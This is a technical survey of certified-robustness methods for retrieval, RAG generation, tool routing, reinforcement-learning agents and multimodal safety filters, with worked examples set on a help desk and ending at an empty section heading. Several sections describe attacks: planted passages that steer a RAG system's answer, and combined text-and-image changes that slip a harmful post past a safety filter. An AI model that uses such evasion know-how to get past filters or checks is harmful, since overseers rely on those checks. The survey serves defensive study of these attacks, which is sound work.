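Masked text is hard for a language model to read. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, replace the selected words with synonyms instead. Their method certifies a language model's label or short answer in four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps only the most important ones.
2. The program makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing randomly selected words in each with synonyms or words that have similar embeddings.
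3. It embeds the copies, groups them into clusters and discards all but the largest cluster.
4. The language model answers each remaining copy, and the most common answer wins.

The certificate holds for up to d changed words if, after allowing for sampling error, the winner's share of the vote exceeds every other answer's share by more than 2γΔ. Here Δ has the same formula as before, with d in place of R, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 meant to describe how well the substitutions preserve meaning.

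The evaluation tested three methods with ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. All three methods used the shortened text. SelfDenoise hides words and asks a language model to fill the gaps. The table gives the average number of word changes that each method is claimed to certify.

| Dataset | Task | Masking alone | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
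| AG News | Topic of news items | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Replacing words with synonyms improves on masking but may invalidate the proof. A mask hides the attacker's word completely, but a synonym still depends on the word it replaces. Suppose a model answers "positive" whenever a sentence contains "thoughtful" or one of its synonyms. Every copy of the original then gets the answer "positive". If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", each copy contains "polite" or one of its synonyms instead. If the two groups of synonyms don't overlap, the share of "positive" answers falls from 100% to 0%. Under the theorem, one change can shift the share by at most 50 percentage points when half the words in each copy are replaced. Wang and colleagues open their paper with this swap, which changes a language model's answer from positive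 to mixed.

Changing one word of the original text can also alter the importance ranking and therefore several words of the shortened text, but the radius counts changes only in the shortened text. After clusters are discarded, the remaining copies are no longer a random sample, and the theorem about clustering rests on the unproved assumption that clustering raises the correct answer's share. The published radii are therefore best read as estimates of stability. Even if the proof were sound, each certificate could fail with a probability of 5%.

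In separate tests with Vicuna, CluCERT's accuracy was 91.0% on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG News. Wang and colleagues don't report Vicuna's accuracy without smoothing, so we can't tell how much smoothing lowered it. The TextBugger attack still succeeded in 41.3% of cases on SST-2 and 29.8% on AG News.

### From the same articles to the same answer

Even if the desk has a sound certificate that a set of rewordings all retrieve the same article, the language model that drafts the reply can still give different answers, because it usually reads the request as well as the article. For an original request q and a rewording q′, the certificate guarantees only that the retrieved material P is the same. The generator G then produces the answers G(q, P) and G(q′, P), which may differ.

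The article might have one part on transferring login codes, for employees who still have their old phone, and another on using a backup code, for those who don't. The model might give the transfer instructions for "I can't log in since I got a new phone" but the backup code instructions for "I can't log in since I replaced my phone", because "replaced" can imply that the old phone is gone. The retrieval certificate would be valid and both drafts would be faithful to the article, but the employee would get different instructions depending on the wording.

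The answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the generator's entire input is unchanged and the generator is deterministic. If the desk retrieves several articles, their order also matters, because a language model may give more weight to the first. Sorting the articles by a fixed identifier before passing them to the generator removes the need to certify the order. Choosing the most probable token at each step removes deliberate randomness, though rounding differences between runs can still change the text.

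The desk can meet the remaining condition by hiding the employee's wording from the generator. Each article could have a stored question, such as "How do I log in after changing phones?", which the generator receives instead of the request. The draft then depends only on the retrieved article, so the retrieval certificate covers it. The desk could also prepare the drafts in advance and have a person check them. But such a draft can't be tailored to details in the request, so it would have to explain both the transfer and the backup code.

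In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this effect separately from retrieval. They gave three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only the correct passages, changed only the query, and always selected the most probable token. Vaguer wording lowered accuracy across the datasets, while redundant details lowered it sharply for biomedical questions but had little effect on general ones. The models mostly recovered from typos in 10% of the words, but the same typos lowered accuracy much more when the models had to answer without the passages.

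Some of this loss is reasonable, because a vaguer question can have a different answer. The measure may also miss changes, since it only checks whether the output contains the expected answer. Two drafts that both contain "backup code" would count as equally correct even if one included an instruction for the employee to wipe the phone first.

Perçin and colleagues also tested retrieval, using two embedding models and BM25, a standard method that matches words. Making a query more formal had the least effect on either kind of retriever. Redundant details affected the embedding models less than BM25, while typos affected them more. Typos in 25% of the words generally did the most damage. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes training encoders on misspelled text to reduce the effect of typos, but this doesn't prove anything about a particular request.

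### Answering from each passage separately

Other certificates cover the generated answer, but against corrupted passages instead of reworded queries. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach, called RobustRAG. It assumes that an attacker can insert a limited number of passages with any content at any position. If a language model reads all the passages together, one malicious passage can determine the whole answer. To prevent this, RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage or small group of passages separately and then combines the answers.

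Their simplest example is a vote over a fixed list of answers. Suppose the desk retrieves ten articles and an attacker can plant one, which pushes out the tenth. The other nine give the same answers as before. If seven of them recommend transferring the codes and two recommend unlocking the account, the planted article can at most make the vote seven to three. In general, the winning answer stays the same if its lead among the unaffected articles is larger than the number of planted ones.

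In a live system, the desk doesn't know which articles are planted, so it must allow for the possibility that each planted article added a vote for the current winner and displaced one for the runner-up. The observed lead must then be more than twice the number of planted articles, so with one planted article the winner needs a lead of at least three votes.

Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from each separate answer, count each keyword at most once per answer, and keep the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the query and these keywords, without seeing the passages.

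Suppose the threshold is three and one passage may be malicious. In the nine unaffected answers, "codes" appears six times, "unlock" twice and "reinstall" once. The attacker can add at most one to each count, so "codes" always reaches the threshold, "reinstall" never does, and "unlock" does only if the attacker adds to its count. This leaves two possible sets of keywords, and the program can run the model on both to find every possible answer. Each further keyword in doubt doubles the number of runs, and Xiang and colleagues do not attempt certification when more than 15 keywords are in doubt.

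For longer texts, the program combines the answers token by token. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns based on each passage separately. One malicious passage can change each token's total by at most 1, so the program picks the leading token when its lead is too large for such a passage to overturn. When the lead is too small, the program uses the token the model would choose without any passages, which the attacker can't influence.

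Xiang and colleagues mainly tested cases where one of ten passages was corrupted. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of questions, they certified that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted passage contained. Calculating that figure requires reference answers, which the desk doesn't have, but it can still list every answer an attacker could cause and check whether a person would accept them all.

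The method needs several passages that support the right answer. If only one help article explains how to log in after changing phones, the others should produce "I don't know", and a single planted article can count as much as the useful one. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that if malicious passages outnumber useful ones, no method can guarantee a correct answer from the passages alone. A well-organised help desk tries to keep one article per problem, so it may lack the repetition the certificate needs.

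RobustRAG also holds the query fixed. The model reads the query each time it answers from a passage, so one rewording could change all ten answers. The limit on the attacker's votes then no longer applies, so the certificate doesn't cover reworded queries.

Tan and colleagues later designed PRA-RAG to avoid the repeated generation. It combines passages in embedding space before the model writes one answer. On Natural Questions, a set of search questions, PRA-RAG took 6.0 seconds per question, compared with 27.0 for RobustRAG. With Mistral-7B and 20% of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded for 1% of questions with PRA-RAG and 9% with RobustRAG, though RobustRAG answered more questions correctly (66% compared with 62%).

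PRA-RAG's certificate is much weaker, because it only limits how far an attack can rotate the combined embedding. The average limits under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, dataset and attack. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine of zero, which usually means their texts have little in common, so an attacker could replace almost all of the content and still stay within many of these limits.

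## Certificates for chosen actions and for combined changes

The help desk could act on a request instead of drafting an answer. It might have tools for unlocking accounts, sending backup codes and searching staff records. A simple way to choose between them is to store a prototype vector for each tool and pass the request to the tool with the nearest prototype.

### Prototypes with different scales

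A tool that handles many kinds of request needs a wider region around its prototype than a specialised tool does. The desk can allow for this by giving each prototype its own distance scale, so that the same distance counts for more when measured from a specialised tool's prototype.

Torres and Mills (2026), in *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, derive a certified radius for this case. Let d(c) be the scaled distance from the embedding to prototype c, and let L(c) be the Lipschitz constant of that distance. If the embedding moves by r, the winner's distance can grow by at most L(w) × r, and a rival's can shrink by at most L(c) × r. The winner w therefore stays nearest as long as the movement is less than

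*the minimum over rivals c of (d(c) − d(w)) / (L(c) + L(w)).*

If every scale is 1, this is the half-margin rule from earlier.

Suppose two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 4, with scales of 1 and 3, and the request is at 1. The scaled distances are 1 and 9, so the radius is (9 − 1)/(1 + 3) = 2. This is exact, because at 3 both scaled distances equal 3. Now add a narrow prototype at −0.2 with a scale of 10. Its scaled distance is 12, so it ranks last, but its radius is only (12 − 1)/(1 + 10) = 1, so the program has to check every rival here too.

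Torres and Mills built their system to answer questions about company databases, where one department may label customers "buyer_id" and another "customer_id". Each prototype represents a role such as "customer identifier". The certificate covers the assignment of a column or other piece of data to a role, but not the routing of requests. To route a request, the system compares it with a second set of prototypes and uses all the similarities, so two requests with the same nearest prototype can still retrieve different data. The help desk uses only the nearest prototype, so it could apply the formula to requests directly.

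The prototypes can also move, because the system computes them partly from the data. Torres and Mills give a condition for this case. In the example with two prototypes, the decision is safe if the request's movement and the largest movement of a prototype add up to less than 2. If each scale can also change by 0.5, this limit falls to 1.2.

Torres and Mills tested the system on the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 54 questions about 12 datasets, and made five attempts at each question. The system succeeded in 258 of 270 attempts, compared with 236 for an agent that used the same language model without the learned prototypes. Averaged over datasets, the scores were 94.67% and 84.13%. These figures measure accuracy on unaltered questions. The experiment doesn't show how stable the assignments are, because Torres and Mills report neither certified radii nor a value for the encoder's Lipschitz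 constant.

### The action with the best worst case

When a routing certificate fails, the help desk can pass the request to a person. A robot moving through a crowd must act at every step, even if it can't certify its preferred action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) gives a rule for choosing an action in such cases. It extends their earlier paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

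In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In a common design, a network learns to estimate each action's value, the total future reward expected after taking it. The program normally takes the action with the highest estimated value. But if an attacker or a faulty sensor has shifted the observed position of a pedestrian, for example, the network estimates values for the wrong situation.

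Everett and colleagues assume a limit on the shift. They push the whole range of possible true positions through the network, using linear bounds similar to CROWN's, and obtain a guaranteed lower bound on each action's value. The robot takes the action with the highest lower bound. Invented numbers show how this can change its choice:

| Action | Value at the observed position | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
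|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Turn left | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The ordinary rule selects going straight, but these bounds can't certify that choice because the two ranges overlap. The robust rule selects turning left, since turning is worth at least 0.60 wherever the pedestrian really is. Everett and colleagues also bound how much worse the robust choice can be than the best action for the true position. No action is worth more than 0.95, so turning left is at most 0.35 worse.

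This guarantee differs from a same-action certificate, which means that every observation in the range leads to the same action. Under the robust rule, a slightly different observation has a different range around it, so the robot may turn right instead. An attacker can still influence what the robot does, but can't trick it into an action whose value is below the computed bound.

The rule doesn't change which tool a help desk chooses if it scores tools by dot product with unit-length vectors. If the request's embedding can move by r, every score can fall by up to r, so the tool with the highest score also has the highest lower bound. The choice can change only if some scores are more sensitive than others. For example, if a vector of length 2 scores 1.0 and a vector of length 1 scores 0.9, a movement of 0.2 can lower the scores to 0.6 and 0.7, so the rule chooses the second tool.

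Everett and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In one, a program balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. An attack that shifted each measurement by up to 0.075 reduced the ordinary program's average to 105 steps. The robust rule restored the average to 200 when set to allow for shifts of up to 0.1. In a collision-avoidance task, the robust rule reduced collisions, but allowing for large shifts made the robot too cautious. At the largest setting shown, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

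These attacks targeted the ordinary rule, and an attacker who targets the robust rule might do more damage. The guarantee also concerns the network's estimates of value, which Everett and colleagues assume training has made correct. They suggest that this assumption fails when acting cautiously leads the robot into situations that were rare in training.

### When one changed step alters the rest

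An action's value includes its later consequences, but the network learned these values from accurate observations. An attacker who can alter one observation can probably alter the next. A changed action also leads to a different situation, so certificates computed for the original sequence may not apply.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, start with a same-action certificate for each step. They average the action values over random noise in the observation and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. If the best two averages are p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

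*(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).*

With σ = 0.25 and averages of 0.7 and 0.5, the radius is about 0.066.

Suppose the help desk's agent takes three steps, with radii of 0.08, 0.03 and 0.05. If an attacker can change each observation by less than 0.03, the first action stays the same, so the second situation is the same, and so on. The smallest radius therefore covers the whole sequence, provided the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way.

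At 0.04, the second action can change. The agent might open the wrong employee's account, and the third radius doesn't apply there. CROP handles this by building a tree. At each step, it works out which actions the attacker could cause, follows each one to the next situation and computes new radii there. The lowest total reward at the end of any branch is a lower bound on the reward under attack. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million branches, although CROP prunes some of them. The search also needs an environment that the program can replay, such as a video game, so it can't be run on the live help desk, where trying an action could unlock a real account.

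CROP's other method adds noise to every observation in a complete run and records the total reward over many runs. If the attacker can change each of H observations by ε, the combined change has length ε√H. The median reward under attack is then at least the recorded reward at the percentile

*Φ(−ε√H / σ).*

With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, this is the 34th percentile for 100 steps. For 10,000 steps, it is the 0.003rd percentile, close to the worst recorded result.

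This proof assumes the attacker's changes are fixed in advance. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a change at one step may depend on earlier states, actions and observations, so the noise no longer has the simple distribution that ordinary smoothing requires. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, credit Kumar and colleagues (2021) with solving this by limiting the total change over the whole run and showing that any adaptive attacker can be reduced to one who makes the entire allowed change at the first step. The usual smoothing bound then applies.

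Wu, Li and colleagues compared nine ways of training agents. The certified results were much better for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, than for Pong. In Pong, the radius rose and fell in a regular pattern as the ball moved, and the tree search gave useful bounds only for very small attacks. Actual attacks never pushed the reward below the certified bounds. In some settings they lowered it exactly to the tree search bound, so that bound could not have been higher.

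A bound on average reward can hide rare disasters. An agent that scores 0 in half its runs and 10 in the other half has the same average as one that always scores 5. Li, Panda and Xiang therefore certify a risk-adjusted value,

*(1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × total reward)),*

where a negative β penalises variable results. With β = −1, the steady agent still gets 5, but the erratic one gets about 0.69. In their experiments, training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, until the agents became so cautious that the bounds fell again.

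### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

The operator may also want to allow for several kinds of change at once. A separate certificate for each kind is not enough. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) shows this for agents that act on structured records instead of embeddings.

In one example, an agent wants to approve a transaction. The record lists a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check. For credit checks, approval is safe up to a score of 0.60. However, the score may have come from a sanctions screen and been mislabeled by a software fault, and the threshold for sanctions screens is 0.08 lower. The score may also be out of date, and its current value could differ by up to 0.10.

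| What is wrong | True score | True threshold | Is approval safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| The score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| The source label | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

The recorded score is 0.14 below the threshold. An outdated score can reduce this margin by up to 0.10 and a wrong label by up to 0.08, so the margin covers either one alone but not both together. Each separate certificate is calculated as if the whole margin were available for one error. With these numbers, any score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 passes both separate checks but fails the joint one.

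The same mistake is possible with embeddings. Separate proofs for changes to the query and changes to the articles don't cover both changing at once, so Sumiya's condition compares the sum of all the movements with a single margin.

CAGE lists every combination of labels that the permitted faults could produce, typically 8 to 18 of them for a single fault. For each combination, it checks the whole range of possible numbers, and it approves the action only if every check passes. Other actions go to a person. There are three versions of the numerical check:

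- CAGE-Exact works when the policy is program code made up of linear conditions. It uses the exact distance to each boundary, so the certificate covers the policy itself.
- CAGE-Lip trains a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to imitate a policy that isn't available in this form. It approves an action only if the network's output exceeds the permitted numerical change for every combination of labels.
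- CAGE-RS applies randomized smoothing to any classifier that imitates the policy.

The last two versions certify the learned classifier, which may disagree with the policy it imitates.

Delattre, Wang and Cao tested 10,000 records based on real payment data, using an approval policy they wrote. Of these, 6,032 were safe as recorded but unsafe somewhere within the permitted range of changes. Applying the policy only to the recorded values approved all 6,032, and a language model acting as judge approved 92%. CAGE-Exact and CAGE-RS approved none. CAGE-Lip approved 1.5%, and 8.2% of all its approvals were unsafe somewhere in the range, because its network had learned the policy imperfectly.

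Delattre, Wang and Cao also used public program code for French social housing, where the income limit depends on the zone. They found 1,773 cases that passed each separate check but failed the joint one. The ordinary rule granted all of them, while CAGE-Exact granted none. The problem can therefore arise under real rules, though they didn't measure how often it does in deployed agents.

On ordinary traffic, CAGE-Exact approved 57% of payment decisions and 46% of decisions based on machine telemetry. The learned versions approved only 2–14%.

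Delattre, Wang and Cao also report what share of the actions that are safe throughout the range were approved. The learned versions approved between 6.5% and 37% of them in most settings and 100% for telemetry. For CAGE-Exact on the housing rules, they report 22–34%, which is puzzling because an exact check should approve every such action. The figure may be a share of all applications.

When there was no written policy, the classifiers were trained on real fraud labels. CAGE-Lip approved 72% of legitimate transactions, but under attack it also approved about 41% of fraudulent ones, compared with 48% for an uncertified classifier. CAGE-RS approved only 4.4% of fraudulent transactions under attack, but it approved just 40% of legitimate ones.

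The permitted range is also an assumption. Delattre, Wang and Cao set it by introducing software faults and measuring the errors. For payment records, the score could drift by more than 0.10 once a record was about ten seconds old. As they allowed older records, the rate of unsafe approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, and every failure fell outside the declared range. The certificate covers a single decision, so an agent could still cause harm through a series of individually approved actions.

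### Changing the text and the image together

The help desk's employee can attach a screenshot, which lets an attacker change the words and the pixels together. Separate smoothing certificates for the text and the image don't combine into one that covers both changes either.

Suppose a safety filter makes many copies of a post, masking some words and adding noise to the picture in each. It flags the post if a classifier calls more than half of the copies harmful. For one post, the classifier calls 90% of the copies harmful. A text change that affects 30% of the copies leaves that share at 60% or more, and a picture change of length σ leaves it at 61% or more. The filter still flags the post after either change alone, but both together can reduce the share to 37%, which is too low to flag it.

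The text change leaves 70% of copies unaffected, and in the worst case only six in seven of those were flagged. The picture change can then reduce that share to about 53%, and 53% of 70% is 37%. An operator could instead apply the two separate bounds in turn, starting the second from the 60% that the first leaves. This gives a sound but looser bound of 23%.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the general joint worst case in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. For each noisy copy, they divide its probability after the attack by its probability before. This ratio is the product of one ratio for the text and one for the picture. The worst possible classifier flags the copies with the lowest combined ratios, and no pair of separate cut-offs for text and picture selects the same copies. A program can find the combined cut-off by solving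 one equation for each text change it has to consider.

They tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a model that checks text and images for harmful content. From a collection of hateful memes, they selected 400 in which the text and the picture each seemed safe alone but were harmful together. The attacker could add tokens to the end of the text and change the picture by a limited Euclidean distance.

On 100 examples where at least one method gave a useful certificate, smoothing only the picture certified an average radius of 3.99 with the text fixed, while the joint method certified 3.76 and also allowed one added token. Smoothing only the text certified an average of 3.26 added tokens, compared with 3.07 for the joint method. Covering both changes therefore reduced the certified averages only slightly in this test. The reduction was larger when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text,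 with the average falling from 1.02 tokens to 0.33.

These radii depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed filter calls a post harmful if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are flagged, or about one in 22,000. This makes it hard for an attacker to hide a harmful post, but a harmless post also counts as harmful if noise causes even a rare false alarm. Delattre, Wu and colleagues checked that noise in the picture alone didn't cause such alarms in their examples. They also report that smoothing makes the filter less accurate on unaltered inputs, mainly because of the changes to the text. An operator would need to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary posts before using this threshold.

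## The cost of certificates and monitors on live traffic

Wu and colleagues needed about three minutes to certify one photograph with 100,000 noisy copies. That is practical in an experiment, but not for a large company's help desk that receives a million requests a day, or about 12 every second. At that volume, the computation needed for a certificate depends mainly on how many times the encoder has to run.

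### Cost per decision

The certificates that need the least computation reuse numbers the search has already produced. The search scores every article, so the rule based on half the score gap needs only a subtraction and a halving. The exact radius also needs the distance between the winning article and each close rival. These distances don't depend on the request, so the desk can compute them in advance. A gallery of 10,000 articles has about 50 million pairs, whose distances fit in 200 megabytes.

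Checking a box takes time proportional to the number of coordinates. With 768 coordinates, finding the worst corner takes about 768 multiplications per rival, but the desk does this only once, when it draws the box. For each live request, it tests whether every coordinate lies between its lower and upper limits, which takes at most 1,536 comparisons.

Neither check covers changes to the raw input. Methods that cover such changes need extra encoder runs or similar work, except for dividing by a proven Lipschitz constant. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, by Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, reports that embedding 100,000 noisy copies of an image with one version of CLIP took 67 seconds on a graphics card from 2018. At that speed, encoding each of the desk's million requests once would take 11 minutes. The table shows the extra time for certificates,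 assuming the same speed for every run.

| Method | Extra encoder runs per request | Extra time on one card for a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact radius in embedding space | 0 | almost none |
| Interval bounds | equivalent of about 2 | 22 minutes |
| Checking 180 listed rewordings | 180 | 1.4 days |
| Smoothing with 12,600 noisy copies | 12,600 | 98 days |

The desk would need about 98 such cards running around the clock to smooth every request. A newer card would shorten all these times, but smoothing would still take thousands of times as much computation as the decision. The faster methods aren't full substitutes, because interval bounds are usually too loose for large encoders and a list of rewordings covers only the texts on it.

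Certification methods differ in memory use as well as running time. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness, note that smoothing needs only enough memory to hold the model and that an operator can split the noisy copies across any number of processors. Interval bounds need few passes but a lot of graphics memory, which limits the size of the model. They add that researchers rarely compare the resources that different kinds of certificate need, so buyers have little information for choosing between them.

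The desk can avoid most of the extra computation by smoothing only the decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as unlocking an account. If these make up 1% of requests, one GPU is enough. Those decisions must then come from the smoothed encoder.

Handling abstentions can cost more than the computation. If the desk can't certify 10% of its requests and passes them to people who spend three minutes on each, they will need 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. A method that uses twice the computation but halves the abstentions could easily save more in wages than it adds in computing costs.

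### Error budgets over many decisions

With a failure probability of 0.001 per certificate, a million requests can produce up to 1,000 false certificates a day on average. This worst case assumes that every request is fragile, meaning that some permitted change alters its decision. If a fifth of the requests are fragile, the average is at most 200.

To bring the expected number of false certificates for the whole day down to 0.001, the desk can allow each of the day's million certificates a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. The chance of even one false certificate that day is then also at most 0.001, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. This holds even if the requests are related.

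The stricter target is surprisingly cheap. The sample-size formula for smoothing depends on the failure probability only through a logarithm, which for 128 coordinates rises from

*ln(129/0.001) ≈ 11.77 to ln(129/10⁻⁹) ≈ 25.58.*

The desk therefore needs about 27,300 noisy copies instead of 12,600, or 2.2 times as many. Keeping the total for a year to 0.001 would take about 33,600 copies, only 2.7 times the original number.

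If the desk keeps using 12,600 copies, it has to allow for a sampling error of 0.074 instead of 0.05. In the earlier RetrievalGuard example, with a measured margin of 0.4, this cuts the certified radius from 0.031 to 0.016. Requests with smaller margins would lose their certificates.

An attacker can also use up the budget by submitting the same fragile request 1,000 times if the program draws fresh noise each time. With α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate could reach 63%. The desk should count each repeat as a separate request in its budget or return the first result for identical requests.

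Deterministic certificates don't use any of this budget. They fail for other reasons, such as a software bug or the wrong encoder version, and one such mistake can invalidate all million certificates at once.

### Reusing certificates

A CLIP user can write new label prompts at any time, and each new set of prompts creates a new classifier that needs its own certificate. Open Vocabulary Certification (OVC), a method by Nirala and colleagues, avoids certifying from scratch when only the labels change.

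New prompts don't change the image's embedding, so the main version of OVC stores the embeddings of all 100,000 noisy copies and computes only the new dot products and votes. This reduced the time per image from 67 seconds to 1.44, a speed-up of about 46 times, and gave exactly the same radius. Reading from disk took most of the remaining time. The speed-up rose to about 1,000 times for the largest version of CLIP tested, because each encoder run took longer.

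The drawback is storage, because each image takes about 205 megabytes and a million requests would take 205 terabytes. Certificates based on an average embedding, like those of Wu and colleagues, need much less because the program has to keep only the average, which takes 512 bytes with 128 coordinates. The desk can compare this average with any number of new articles without adding to the failure probability, because one error bound covers every distance.

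Another version of OVC saves storage by reusing the certificate of a similar set of prompts. Nirala and colleagues looked for similar sets by comparing their predictions on each image. They had first tried choosing the stored set whose text embeddings were closest to the new ones, but even sets with a cosine similarity above 0.98 could give very different shares of the vote to the winning label.

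The program makes 10,000 noisy copies of the image, using the same noise as before, and finds the stored set that agrees with the new one most often. If the two disagree on at most 1% of copies, the program reuses the stored certificate for the new set, but lowers the winner's share of the vote by an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate. For example, if the winner had at least 90% of the vote and the bound is 1.2%, the new share is at least 88.8%. With σ = 0.25, the radius falls from 0.320 to 0.304. The total failure probability is the sum of the failure probabilities for the stored certificate and the disagreement estimate. If no stored set agrees well enough, the program runs the full certification.

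The speedup is modest. This version ran between 0.94 and 3.27 times as fast as starting again, depending on the encoder, dataset and noise level, so it was slightly slower in the worst case. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, only about 30% of images had a stored set that agreed closely enough.

The printed procedure also has a small statistical error. It uses the same 10,000 copies to choose the best of up to 70 stored sets and to bound that set's disagreement. The chosen set is likely to look better than it is, so the program should divide the failure probability for this step by 70, which raises the bound only slightly.

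The fastest version replaces the stored embeddings with a fitted normal distribution. It takes 8.4 megabytes per image and is about 137 times as fast as full certification, but it sometimes gives a radius larger than the certified one. Nirala and colleagues reduce the winner's share by 1% to prevent this. The reduction worked in nearly all their tests but has no proof, so these radii are estimates.

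### What invalidates a stored certificate

A new article can invalidate a stored certificate because it adds another boundary. In the earlier example, adding article c cut the radius from 0.71 to 0.32. The desk doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation, since the new radius is the smaller of the old radius and the distance to the new article's boundary. Updating a million stored requests with 768 coordinates each mainly takes 768 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

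Removing a rival article cannot shrink the true radius, so the stored certificate remains valid, but removing the winning article invalidates the certificate. An edited article gets a new vector, so the desk should treat the edit as a removal followed by an addition.

A new encoder invalidates all existing certificates, because it can move every vector. The desk has to embed its requests and articles again and recompute the certificates. Changing the noise level or the denoiser also invalidates smoothing certificates.

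Old certificates can sometimes be reused when the new model is nearly identical to the old one. OVC adapts a method that Ugare and colleagues developed for models compressed by rounding or removing weights. In experiments on those models, the original and compressed versions never disagreed on more than 1% of noisy copies, so the old certificates could usually be reused with a small correction. A retrained encoder may disagree with the old one more often, so the desk would have to measure the disagreement for each request.

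### Approximate search

Approximate search examines only part of the gallery, so it can miss a rival such as c and make the certified radius too large. The help desk has no reason to take this risk, because exact search over 10,000 articles takes about 8 million multiplications, usually much less than one encoder run. Systems with hundreds of millions of items usually use approximate search.

The standard measure of such a search is recall, the share of the true nearest items it returns. Operators normally measure recall by running test queries, but *SOLO* (Chávez, 2026) describes an index whose recall they can compute before serving any queries.

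SOLO picks 2% of the items at random as landmarks and lists every item under its nearest landmarks. For a query, it finds the nearest landmarks and computes the exact distance to every item on their lists. A gallery of 100 million items has two million landmarks. If each item appears on 16 lists, a list has 800 items on average. If SOLO reads 256 lists for a query, it examines about 200,000 items, or 0.2% of the gallery.

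Apart from ties, the search returns a true neighbour if and only if the query and that neighbour share a landmark. The operator can therefore run an exact search once on a sample of real queries and count how many of the true neighbours share a landmark with their query. One pass gives the recall for every combination of list settings. In Chávez's tests, the computed and measured recall usually agreed to within 0.0001. They agreed that closely even on a collection of 100 million web passages where recall was only 0.77 to 0.90.

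This certified recall is an average over queries like those in the sample, and Chávez says it is "not a per-query statement". At 99% recall for the top ten, a million queries a day miss about 100,000 true neighbours. The misses are concentrated in hard queries, and an attacker can look for them. Recall for the top ten also leaves out rivals further down the list, and one of them may have the nearest boundary.

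The same design can support a certificate for an individual query if the operator runs one exact search for it, perhaps overnight for a list of important requests. The exact search gives the true radius, but the operator must also show that the approximate search will still examine the winner after the query moves. Suppose the query and the winner share a landmark that is 0.60 from the query, and the nearest landmark outside the chosen 256 is at 0.80. By the half-margin rule, the shared landmark stays among the nearest 256 if the query moves by less than 0.10. If the true radius is 0.32, the certified radius for the approximate search is the smaller of the two, 0.10. The certificate also requires the system to find the nearest landmarks exactly.

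### Rounding differences between batches

Encoders usually process requests in batches, and rounding can give the same text a slightly different embedding depending on which other texts are in its batch.

*Exact Sparse Assignment with Costly Target Embeddings* (Hasani Balyani, Movahhedrad and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) describes a program that matches records one-to-one between two databases, such as the product catalogues of two shops. The program starts with text comparisons, which take little compute, and calculates embeddings only where they could change the best matching. It stops when it can prove that no possible values of the missing embeddings would lead to a better matching.

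The audit of the certificates used the embeddings kept from each run, computed the missing ones and solved the full problem. All 120 timed runs had found the best matching. When the results were instead checked against a stored cache of embeddings computed in different batches, 45 of the 120 runs would have failed, although none of the certificates was wrong. On the cached embeddings, the matchings fell short of the best by at most 2.49 × 10⁻⁶, so rounding had changed which of the nearly tied matchings came out best.

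An auditor who re-encodes a request from last week may therefore find a different winner, even though the certificate was valid for the vector the desk used. The desk can prevent this confusion by storing that vector. A vector of 768 32-bit numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, so storing the vectors for a million daily requests takes about 3 gigabytes a day.

If the certificate should also hold across batches, the desk could subtract 0.002 from every embedding radius to allow for rounding, and abstain when nothing remains. With 16-bit arithmetic, Hasani Balyani and colleagues saw individual coordinates shift by up to about 0.001. For most of their combinations of dataset and encoder, the largest movement of a whole vector was between 0.0012 and 0.0017. But these are only the movements they measured, and another batch could produce a larger one.

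The method didn't save time in these tests. With small groups, it needed between 7% and 95% of the embeddings, depending on the dataset. In the timed runs, which used larger groups, it computed nearly all the embeddings and took half a second longer on average than encoding everything at the start.

### Comparing each decision with past ones

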